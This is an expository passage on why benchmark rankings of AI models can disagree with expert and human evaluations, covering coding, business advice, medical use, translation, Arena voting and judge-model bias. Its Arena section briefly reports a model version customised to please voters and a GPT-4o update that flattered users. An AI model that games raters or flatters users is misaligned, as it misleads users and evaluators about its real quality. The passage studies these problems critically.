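Claude Sonnet 4.5 is first in both columns, so a developer picking the best of the five would have chosen it from either column. GPT-5 falls from second to joint last, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises from fourth to second. The benchmark's omission of code quality could explain these changes, because the maintainers' reasons for rejection showed GPT-5 to be much weaker in that area than the Anthropic models.

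The evidence for a reversal is still thin. METR regards only the general drop as robust, because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length and the estimates extend well beyond the data. GPT-5's lead on the automated tests is also uncertain. It passed the tests on 61 of the roughly 95 issues and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors if the two results are independent.

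A benchmark can record progress that reviewers hardly notice, as happened between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more issues, but maintainers accepted barely more of its patches. Many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them but fell short on code quality.

Some disagreements between tests and maintainers arise because the tests are faulty, not because they leave out something maintainers check. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that the benchmark has flawed tests and that material from it has leaked into training data. It also explains that developers write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected acceptable work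 on only one. Repaired tests would make the benchmark fairer but still would not measure design.

### Scoring whether a maintainer would merge the code

Cognition built FrontierCode to measure what ordinary tests leave out. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the criteria for the first version and marked some as blockers, meaning they would not merge a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, however good its style. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

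Programs check whether the code works, follows the project's formatting rules and changes only the files it should. They also run the tests the model wrote on the original code, where they should fail because the problem is still there. A judge model then assesses code quality against the maintainer's written instructions. Since a valid solution may use different function names from the reference, another language model adapts the reference tests to each solution.

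One task shows a flaw that a test of behaviour can miss. Cognition asked models to write a single function for printing warnings and to use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and printed the other lines directly. Users would see the same text as if every line had gone through the function. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the other lines would still go to the old place. The rubric counts this as a blocker.

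Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a stricter version of FrontierCode 1.1, with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Some criteria test thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in a related part of the program, the model should fix it in both places. Cognition scored eight models on both versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
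|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

The top two stay in place, while Cognition's own model, SWE-2, drops from third to sixth. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also swap places, so 4 of the 28 pairs of models change order, giving a tau of 0.71. In two of those four pairs, the models are less than half a point apart on one version, so those changes could easily be noise. The largest change is between SWE-2 and Grok 4.7, with SWE-2 going from 2.4 points ahead to 4.7 points behind.

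SWE-2's score probably fell because of a weakness it shares with Kimi K3 that the older tasks did not expose, rather than because Cognition had tuned it to those tasks. SWE-2 is a version of Kimi K3 with further training, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). The two had the largest drops of the eight models. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version of the benchmark and by 6.2 on the new one, so the benefit of Cognition's training carried over in full.

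The new version changed both the tasks and the criteria, so the table cannot show which change altered the ranking. Both columns also come from automated evaluation, so although they show that a more demanding benchmark can rank models differently, they don't show whether the new ranking is closer to the one maintainers would give after reading the patches.

A model's rank can also differ between other coding benchmarks. In the comparison Cognition published with SWE-2, Claude Fable 5.1 came second of seven models on FrontierCode 1.1 but sixth on DeepSWE 1.1, another set of software tasks. It was 3.4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCode and 5.3 points behind it on DeepSWE. FrontierCode's score came from only 100 tasks, so the 3.4-point lead could be luck.

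### Professional advice and office work

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions that have no single correct answer. For the study, 47 business experts wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. One question is whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy, given its debt limit and profit target. For each question, the expert who wrote it also wrote a checklist of five to ten things that a good answer should do.

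Two experts graded every answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including reasoning and knowledge of local rules, then marked the checklist and ranked the answers. Grading all six answers to one question took about five hours, and the whole project took more than 4,000 hours. An answer counted as solving the question if it averaged at least 3 on the five qualities and met at least 60% of the checklist. By that standard, Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions, GPT-5.5 51.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 34.1%.

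The researchers then tried two older automated measures, BLEU and ROUGE, on 32 questions for which an expert had written a full answer. BLEU counts the word sequences that a model's answer shares with the expert's, and ROUGE measures overlap similarly. They also gave the experts' grading forms to a judge model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, which graded answers to all 413 questions.

| Model | Experts, 32 questions | BLEU | ROUGE | Experts, 413 questions | Judge model, 413 questions |
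|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.15 | 3.7 | 0.43 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.78 | 3.5 | 0.41 | 3.91 | 4.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.68 | 4.1 | 0.43 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.57 | 3.5 | 0.41 | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.30 | 3.5 | 0.41 | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| Mistral Large | 3.10 | 2.4 | 0.36 | 3.04 | 2.72 |

The experts ranked Fable 5 first, BLEU ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first, and ROUGE tied the two. A company that followed BLEU would have chosen a model that the experts rated 0.47 points lower than Fable 5 on their five-point scale. BLEU gives no credit for a sound recommendation worded differently from the reference answer, so it misses most of what the experts were checking.

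The experts' preference is well established, because on the full set every model differed from the next by far more than chance would explain. But Arnal and colleagues did not test whether Opus's lead on BLEU was due to chance, and with 32 questions it might be. The top choice did change, but without that test the evidence for a rank reversal is incomplete.

The judge model ranked all six models in the same order as the experts, on both the five qualities and the checklist. It gave the best models higher scores and the worst models lower scores than the experts did, so the gap between first and last was 1.82 points, compared with 1.10 for the experts.

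Agreement was weaker on individual questions. Tau between the judge's ranking of the six answers and a single expert's was 0.47 to 0.51, depending on the grading method. Tau between two experts was even lower, at 0.34 to 0.43. Arnal and colleagues argue that the judge's figures are high only because it spreads its scores more widely. This is not very convincing, since stretching the scores does not change tau, although a wider spread could reduce the number of ties. A stronger reason for caution is that they tested only one judge model.

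The five qualities were also correlated, each at between 0.63 and 0.82 with the average of the other four. Every measure the experts used put the same four models on top in the same order. A benchmark that left out one of these qualities would probably still have ranked Fable 5 first.

GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI and human work across many occupations, shows a weaker conflict involving how documents look. In the first results, from September 2025, experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, compared with 38.8% for OpenAI's own GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 had higher published scores on two prominent automated benchmarks, leading 85.7% to 80.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 74.9% to 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified.

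OpenAI reported that Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Neither automated benchmark measures layout, though it matters to someone who has to send the slides to a client. Experts who cared less about presentation might have preferred GPT-5.

These results do not pass the test for a documented reversal. If experts made one comparison on each of the 220 public tasks, their preference for Opus would be about 1.9 standard errors. GPT-5's lead on GPQA Diamond is about 1.3 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent, and its lead on SWE-bench Verified is negligible. The benchmarks also were not designed to predict the quality of office work, although buyers often use such scores as a general guide.

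The experts' ranking soon changed. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking had matched or beaten professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, and it advertised the model's better spreadsheets and presentations. Developers can work on a model's weaknesses once they know about them, so an old expert ranking may be a poor guide to newer models.

### When the result depends on the user

Some qualities appear only when a person uses the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked.

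When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the ranking depended on the task. Llama 3 named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time, GPT-4o 94.7% and Command R+ 90.8%. On what to do next, GPT-4o was right 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%. A test of diagnosis alone would therefore have ranked Llama 3 first, even though it was the worst of the three at recommending what to do next.

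People using the models did far worse. With each of the three models, they named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. Users often left out important details and did not always recognise the right suggestion when the model offered it alongside several others.

Neither standard medical exam questions nor tests with a language model playing the patient predicted these failures. A simulated patient tends to report symptoms more completely than a real one and to follow the advice more closely.

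Users of the three models did about equally badly at naming conditions, so the study does not show a rank reversal. Llama 3's lead of more than eight points over Command R+ when tested alone had almost no practical value. A health service that chose a model by its exam scores could also have missed the more important result that none of the three helped people more than the sources they would have used anyway. The models date from 2024, so the gap may be smaller with current ones.

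### Whether a better rubric is enough

One remedy is for benchmark builders to ask experts what they check, write it down and have a program or judge model apply it. *EuroExec* supports this. BLEU ranked the wrong model first, whereas a judge model given the experts' own criteria reproduced their whole ranking. The experts also agreed more when they scored against written requirements. The correlation between two experts' scores for the same answer was 0.52 on the checklist and 0.29 on the five general qualities.

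But greater consistency can come from measuring less. In one example from Arnal and colleagues, two experts gave an answer about the grocery chain nearly the same checklist score, 2 and 1.5 out of 8, but one rated its practical usefulness 5 out of 5 and the other rated it 2. They nearly agreed on how much of the checklist the answer covered, but disagreed about whether an executive could use it.

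Experts' preferences also go beyond their checklists. When the same expert ranked the answers by preference and scored them on the checklist, tau between the two orders was 0.67, compared with 0.77 between the preference ranking and the scores for the five qualities. Some of this difference may come from ties, since a list of five to ten items cannot separate six answers very finely. But the experts may also have been responding to things the question's author had not thought to list.

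FrontierCode's history also suggests that experts miss some requirements until they have examined many attempts. Its first version already had criteria from expert maintainers, whom Cognition had asked to try to cheat their own rubrics. Less than five months later, Cognition published a version with many more blocking criteria. Its reviewers also kept finding unusual cases that the projects' own code handled badly. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project had merged, up from 60% in the first version.

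In the medical study, the models usually gave good answers when they received the full description, so they would have scored well even on a more detailed rubric. The failures came from what people typed and what they did with the replies. An evaluation would have to include real users, or simulated ones that make the same mistakes, to show which model helps people most.

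## When people disagree about which model is best

Two groups of people can rank the same models differently, so a benchmark ranking that differs from one group's may match the other's. When a benchmark and a human evaluation rank models differently, a developer needs to know who judged the outputs, how long they took and what rules they followed before concluding that the benchmark is wrong.

### Crowd workers and professional translators

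In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators rescore entries from the 2020 WMT translation contest. They chose ten sets of translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English, with two or three of each ten written by people and the rest produced by machines. Six professionals per language pair marked errors under MQM, with 5 penalty points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. Another six professionals per pair gave each segment of text an overall score from 0 to 6, and crowd workers used the same scale.

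These are the average scores for Chinese to English, with ranks in brackets.

| Translation | Crowd workers (0 to 6) | Professionals (0 to 6) | Professionals (penalty points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |
| WeChat AI | 4.99 (8) | 4.02 (4) | 5.13 (4) |
| Tencent | 5.04 (6) | 3.99 (5) | 5.19 (5) |
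| OPPO | 5.07 (4) | 3.99 (5) | 5.20 (6) |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 5.34 (7) |
| DeepMind | 5.07 (3) | 3.97 (8) | 5.41 (8) |
| DiDi | 4.91 (9) | 3.95 (9) | 5.48 (9) |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) | 5.85 (10) |

The crowd workers ranked a machine first and one of the human translations seventh. Both groups of professionals ranked the two human translations highest and put the machines in almost the same order. On the shared scale, Kendall's tau between the crowd workers and the professionals is only 0.22.

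Some of this disagreement is probably noise. The crowd's top eight are within 0.12 points of one another, and each segment got only one crowd rating, compared with three professional ones. But the professionals saw a gap of about a quarter of a point between the human translations and the best machine, while the crowd workers saw almost none, which is stronger evidence that the two groups really differ.

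For English to German, the same comparison gives a tau of 0.87, so expertise mattered much less. The main disagreement was over a paraphrase that linguists had written to differ as much as possible from the wording of existing translations. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, while crowd workers ranked it fifth and the contest's own raters ranked it last of the ten. Freitag and colleagues think less careful raters favour literal translations because these are easier to check against the original. The contest's raters for this pair were a mix of researchers and translators, so some professional experience apparently didn't prevent the problem.

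The choice of raters also changed how good the automated metrics looked. When the researchers replaced the contest's official human scores with the professionals' penalty points, the average tau between metrics and people rose from 0.44 to 0.64 for English to German, and from 0.31 to 0.44 for Chinese to English. Some apparent errors by the metrics had been errors by the official raters. These figures cover only machine translations. When human translations were included, the average tau with the professionals fell below 0.2 in both language pairs, because the metrics' scores did not reflect the higher quality of the human translations.

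### What reviewers find when they have more time

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, tested whether WMT's more recent annotators work too fast. They took eight English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 contest, one by a person and seven by the top-rated systems. They recruited 13 professional translators through editing tests and interviews to use a new protocol called RATE, in which a reviewer rates the severity of each error from 1 to 5, then scores accuracy and fluency separately out of 100. A second group, of in-house evaluators, followed WMT's own ESA protocol with some added examples. These evaluators were native Russian speakers who spoke English well, but they did not need translation experience.

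| | WMT24 annotators | In-house evaluators | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |

The professionals took 11 times as long as the WMT24 annotators and marked seven times as many errors. The new protocol cannot be the main reason for the extra errors, because the in-house evaluators found five times as many as the WMT24 annotators with nearly the same protocol as WMT. Popov and colleagues changed the annotators' time, selection, training and pay together, so their data can't separate the effects of these changes.

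The professionals marked 90% of the errors that the WMT24 annotators had found, while the WMT24 annotators had caught only 21% of the errors the professionals marked. A fussy reviewer can produce a longer list by objecting to good sentences, but this overlap and the difference in major errors suggest that the professionals' extra marks were not just matters of taste.

Two automated error detectors did better than the WMT24 annotators on this measure. XCOMET-XXL found 33% of the errors the professionals marked, and a judge model built on GPT-4o found 44%. The measure does not penalize marking correct text, so part of that advantage may come from marking more text.

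The three groups also ranked the translations differently. The last column averages the professionals' accuracy and fluency scores.

| Translation | WMT24 annotators | In-house evaluators | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 90.5 (1) | 76.0 (1) | 83.9 (2) |
| Unbabel-Tower70B | 89.4 (2) | 70.6 (5) | 78.6 (4) |
| Human translation | 89.1 (3) | 73.0 (3) | 83.9 (1) |
| Claude 3.5 | 88.5 (4) | 75.5 (2) | 80.6 (3) |
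| Yandex | 86.8 (5) | 70.6 (4) | 78.3 (5) |
| GPT-4 | 85.7 (6) | 70.0 (6) | 76.5 (6) |
| ONLINE-G | 85.6 (7) | 68.0 (7) | 74.4 (7) |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.2 (8) | 63.2 (8) | 70.2 (8) |

Unbabel's system, which ranked first on automatic metrics that year, dropped the most. The WMT24 annotators placed it just above Claude 3.5, but both slower groups placed it below, by 5 points and 2 points. This is not a documented reversal, because the WMT24 scores for these segments show no statistically significant differences among the top seven translations. The professionals' scores sort the eight into seven distinct levels, so the slower review mostly ranked translations that the quick one had not separated.

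Even by the professionals' own marks, which translation is best depends on the measure. The human translation leads narrowly when accuracy and fluency count equally, and by 3 points on fluency alone. Dubformer comes first, and the human translation third, on accuracy alone and when the marked errors are converted into MQM penalty points.

Five of the paper's six authors work at Yandex, whose system is in the table. It ranks fifth with both the WMT24 annotators and the professionals, so the new protocol gave it no obvious advantage overall. However, the paper argues that existing methods undervalue fluency, and Yandex's system ranks third on fluency but sixth on accuracy. It ranks fourth on the paper's recommended summary score, which adds up the severity of all errors. A replication by a group with no system in the contest would be more convincing.

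### How far careful annotators agree

In the 2025 WMT contest, agreement between annotators ranged from very weak to almost perfect, depending on the language pair. The organisers measured it by giving all the annotators for a language pair the same control task. Kocmi and colleagues found that neither annotators' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted agreement. The Ukrainian annotators, who were the fastest, agreed with each other much more than the Chinese ones, who spent about four times as long on each segment.

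Correlation between annotators depends partly on how much the translations differ, so a high correlation does not necessarily mean careful work. In Egyptian Arabic, where agreement was highest, the systems' average scores ranged from 0.9 to 77, so annotators could agree by noticing which systems had used the wrong variety of Arabic. The Chinese averages ranged from 70.5 to 88.4, and telling those systems apart took finer judgment. The organisers list only one annotator each for English to Czech and Czech to German, so agreement cannot be measured for those pairs.

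A researcher with translation experience then rechecked the Serbian results and found clear mistakes in the official annotation. Annotators had left some nonexistent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors. When the researcher re-annotated 40 documents in nine translations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Shy-hunyuan-MT and GPT-4.1 stayed near the top. But Claude 4 and the online service ONLINE-B, which the official annotators had scored at about 90, now looked no better than UvA-MT, which they had scored at 76. UvA-MT had written in the wrong alphabet, and some official annotators had penalised it heavily for that.

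The researcher also marked unusually natural and idiomatic passages, which ordinary error marking ignores. GemTrans, a system from the middle of the official ranking, had the largest share of its words in such passages, 5.7%, compared with about 4.2% for the human translation, but it also had errors in 9.6% of its words. One person's view of 40 documents cannot replace the official ranking, but it shows how a method that only subtracts points for errors can underrate a translation with real strengths.

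*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently professional translators score translations. When two of them scored the same English-to-Japanese translation out of 100, their scores differed by 17 to 20 points on average. When one translator scored the same text twice, the scores differed by 8 to 14 points. Averaging over many texts removes much of this noise, but rankings can still change when scores are close. The human translation came fifth of ten when annotators saw one translation at a time, and third when they saw three or four together. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called Algharb swapped first place in one setting, though their scores were always within a point of each other.

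Showing annotators three translations together instead of one at a time also cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds, while agreement between annotators improved slightly. Annotators save time when they don't have to reread the source for every translation, so time alone is a poor measure of how careful they were. But they also marked fewer errors per segment, 1.5 instead of 1.9, so they may have missed some errors even though they agreed more.

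Repeating a whole evaluation can produce a different winner. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examined three studies, each repeated twice by other teams using closely matched methods. In all three cases, one repeat agreed with the original and the other did not. One study compared written summaries of basketball games. Raters in the original study and the first repeat ranked a simple template program last, but raters in the second repeat ranked it first.

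Huidrom and Belz then had several groups of judge models rate the same texts. Each group's ratings strongly supported the original study's results, which suggests that something had gone wrong in the repeat that disagreed. Many of the groups shared models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Using judge models to choose which human ratings to trust is also circular if those ratings are then used to test whether judge models are reliable, because the ratings that are kept will tend to agree with the judges.

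### Public votes and private testing

The best-known public voting site is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. It turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that

probability that i beats j = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then rescales them so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, it rates about 70 points higher. If B also wins 60% against C, the formula predicts that A would win 69% against C, even if nobody has compared them. This lets Arena rank hundreds of models without testing every pair, but it assumes that a single scale can represent people's preferences. If A is best at poetry and C at tax questions, the prediction will depend on what visitors ask.

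Length and style can win votes too. A long answer with headings may look thorough, and a friendly tone may persuade a voter who can't check the facts. An analyst can estimate the effect of length by adding a term to the formula:

log odds that i beats j = βᵢ − βⱼ + γ(Lᵢ − Lⱼ),

where L is the length of each answer and γ is the advantage that extra length brings, estimated from all the votes. Suppose X beats Y in 55% of votes, which is a log odds of 0.20, and its answers are 300 words longer. If 300 extra words are worth 0.25 in log odds, X's own advantage is −0.05, and Y would win about 51% of votes between answers of equal length. But some long answers win because the extra words are useful, and this correction removes the credit for those as well.

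**The Llama 4 episode.** In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the site. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because they did not find it better than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a different version from the one it released, "optimized for conversationality". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please human voters. They published more than 2,000 of the customised version's head-to-head results and added the released version to the site.

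The voters and the disappointed users had tried different models, so this was not a rank reversal. The ranking still misled anyone who chose Llama 4 because of it. Tuning a model to please its raters can also harm the released product. That same month, OpenAI found that a GPT-4o update that had done well in A/B tests flattered users.

**Testing many versions in private.** *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 unreleased Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release. Companies could test several versions under code names and publish only the best one's score. The published score therefore tends to overstate the model's quality, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck (the winner's curse).

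To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. These versions received 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. Their 17-point gap is indeed only about 1.1 standard errors. But this doesn't answer the objection that a company may choose which of two noisy scores to publish. The 38-point gap between the larger versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer one of them.

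The two sides also disagree about how much private testing can raise a score. A simulation by Singh and colleagues suggested a large gain, but one part of their paper puts it at about 100 points for 10 versions and another at about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

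By a rough estimate, if Meta's 27 versions had all been equally good and their ratings as uncertain as those of the two identical copies, the highest rating would have been about 21 points too high on average. That is enough to pass several close rivals, but it corresponds to winning only 53% of votes instead of 50%.

Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes with the companies the paper criticises. They disclose that they began the study after entering Cohere's own models on the leaderboard. LMArena replied that any developer could test private versions and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

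Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which sets out its rules as of April 2026, still lets developers test several versions privately. If a company later releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes are a good remedy for the winner's curse. A company that offers a model on Arena shortly before its public release must also confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit on the number of private versions and publication of every score.

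Collecting new votes can't settle whether pleasing voters makes a model better. Arena's operators argued, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that it is good if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. That is reasonable for a chat product. But when Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of Arena-style requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena noted that a judge model had graded that test, so the result does not prove that human voters would have had the same preference. Still, a developer whose customers need correct tax advice should not assume that a model tuned for Arena will be better at giving it.

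### Biases of judge models

A judge model can have the same biases as a person voting in a hurry. It may give higher grades to longer answers (verbosity bias), or to answers with confident wording and neat formatting (style bias). Many judge models also favour an answer because of its position, whether first or second, and some prefer their own answers, possibly because a model assigns the highest probability to its own phrasing.

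A bias changes the ranking only if it affects the candidates unequally. For example, if a judge adds five points only to answers from its own developer's model, that model will finish one point ahead of a candidate that is four points better. A developer can detect position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders, and verbosity bias by padding some answers without adding information. Self-preference is harder to measure with one judge, because the model it favors might really be the best. Comparing the judge's grades with those of other judges and people gives a better estimate.

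Judge models and casual voters can both favour long, polished answers, so close agreement between them is weak evidence that either has picked the best model.

An AI judge's scores can also change with the language of its instructions. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had six judge models score the same AI-written software on 55 tasks, with instructions in eight languages. In 7 of the 15 pairs of judges, which judge gave the higher average score depended on the language, by more than chance would explain. GPT-4o's average score was 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish.

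The study found that the judge models changed places in the ranking, but it does not test whether the ranking of the software they judged changed. It does show that if a developer scored one candidate with English instructions and another with Spanish ones, the comparison could be unfair, because the language could outweigh a real difference in quality. Using a different judge for each candidate would be just as risky.

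Mahmood and colleagues propose a correction that requires no human ratings. For each judge and language, they compute

interaction = (judge's average in that language) − (judge's overall average) − (all judges' average in that language) + (overall average),

and subtract it from the judge's scores in that language. Here is how it works with two invented judges.

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
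| Judge 1, original average | 80 | 50 |
| Judge 2, original average | 50 | 60 |
| Judge 1, corrected average | 70 | 60 |
| Judge 2, corrected average | 60 | 50 |

Judge 1 averages 65 overall, English scores average 65 across all judges, and the grand average is 60. Judge 1's interaction in English is therefore 80 − 65 − 65 + 60 = 10, and subtracting this lowers its English score to 70. After correction, Judge 1 is ten points more generous in both languages.

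The formula makes the judges' order the same in every language, so consistency alone doesn't prove that the corrected scores are better. A test against human preferences gives some evidence that they are. On pairs of answers in seven languages, a panel of five judges agreed with the human choice 68.7% of the time before correction and 76.6% after. The method cannot find a bias that all the judges share, such as marking every Swahili answer too low. It could also remove a real difference if one judge understands a language better than the others.

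### What makes a human evaluation careful

A careful evaluation needs reviewers who can recognise the mistakes that matter for the task. Job titles are only a rough guide to this ability, since a group that included translators ranked a good paraphrase below every machine's output. Popov and colleagues had candidates edit translations and check facts before hiring them. A developer can similarly plant known errors in a few sample outputs and see which reviewers find them.

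How long reviewers need depends on the task. A developer can check whether a time limit is long enough by giving some reviewers the same outputs with no limit. If they find many more serious errors, or rank the candidates differently, the limit is too short. Reviewers also need to see enough of the work. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that people who rate isolated sentences cannot detect errors that appear only in context.

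Reviewers shouldn't know which model produced an output, since they may favour a familiar name or judge AI work more harshly. Freitag and colleagues hid the systems' names and shuffled both the documents and the translations for each rater. Even with the names hidden, someone who uses a model every day may recognise its style.

More than one person should rate each output, and every rater should see all the candidates. In the Chinese-to-English study, the strictest professional rater gave an average of 6.27 penalty points and the most lenient gave 3.50. That gap is over three times the difference between the best and worst systems. If each rater had judged a different system, the ranking would mostly have reflected how strict each rater was.

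The number of ratings needed depends on the material. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reaching an expected tau of 0.9 with their full results would take 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. For a fixed budget, rating three consecutive sentences from each of many documents worked better than rating longer stretches of fewer documents.

Finally, evaluators should write down their protocol before they see any results. It should state what counts as an error, how marks become scores, how scores are averaged, and how to score a good output that breaks an instruction, as some of the Serbian translations did. Evaluators should also publish who the reviewers were, how long they took and how well they agreed, so that others can judge how much weight the ranking deserves.

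## How often the two disagree

No general rate exists for how often automated and careful evaluation rank models differently. Studies have found that the two pick the same candidate in anywhere from about half of all pairs to every pair. The rate depends on the candidates, the automated measure and the people who judge the outputs.

### The measured rates

Several studies give enough detail to compare. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) had experts and judge models score answers to questions about language and literature. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how chat assistants misuse what they remember about a user. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) checked how well automated measures reproduced the human rankings in the 2025 translation contest. The table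 also includes Gao and colleagues' comparison of judge models with public votes on Arena, the *EuroExec* study of business advice, and the 2024 TREC search contest. The oldest entry is the 2021 study by Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues that proposed pairwise accuracy.

| Study | Candidates | Human raters | Automated evaluation | Pairs | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EuroExec* | 6 chat models | Two experts per answer | Judge model with the experts' criteria | 15 | 100% |
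| Foster and colleagues | 17 language models | Six experts, one score per answer | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 136 | 97% |
| TREC 2024, all entries | 75 search systems | Assessors, 27 queries | Judge model | 2,775 | 94% |
| Gao and colleagues, best method | 18 chat models | Arena voters | GPT-4o as judge | 153 | 93% |
| Lavie and colleagues, best measure | About 20 translation systems per language pair | One annotation per translation | GPT-4.1 as judge | About 190 in each of 14 language pairs | 85% |
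| Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021 | 4,380 translation systems | 2.3 million judgments | COMET, a learned metric | 3,344 | 83% |
| TREC 2024, 15 best entries | 15 search systems | Assessors, 27 queries | Judge model | 105 | 78% |
| Lavie and colleagues, CometKiwi | About 20 translation systems per language pair | One annotation per translation | Learned metric without a reference | About 190 in each of 14 language pairs | 52% |
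| Pulipaka and colleagues | 8 chat models | Six annotators, 150 ratings | Kimi-K2-Thinking as judge | 28 | Not reported |

The last column shows pairwise accuracy, converted from tau for TREC and for Gao and colleagues. It counts every pair, including those that people could barely tell apart. The share of pairs ranked in opposite orders therefore overstates the share of true reversals, where the human and automated evaluations must both show a difference larger than chance would explain.

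On 102 responses in PersistBench, the judge model gave exactly the annotator's score, on a scale from 1 to 5, only 54% of the time. Its ranking of models still followed the human ranking fairly closely, because errors on single answers partly cancel out when scores are averaged. Gao and colleagues found that the judges best at picking the better of two answers were not always the best at ranking models.

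Human and automatic evaluations can also agree much less often on which system is best overall than on which of two systems is better. In the 2025 WMT translation contest, the automatic ranking put the system with the best human score first in only 2 of 16 language pairs.

### Two cases of high agreement

Experts in linguistics, philosophy and literature wrote the LALA benchmark's 236 open-ended questions, each with an ideal answer. Six of these experts scored 17 models' answers as 0, 1 or 2. The researchers then reworded 222 of the questions in up to ten ways and had the models answer the new versions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored those answers against the same ideal answers, and its ranking agreed with the experts' on 132 of the 136 pairs of models, a Kendall's tau of 0.94.

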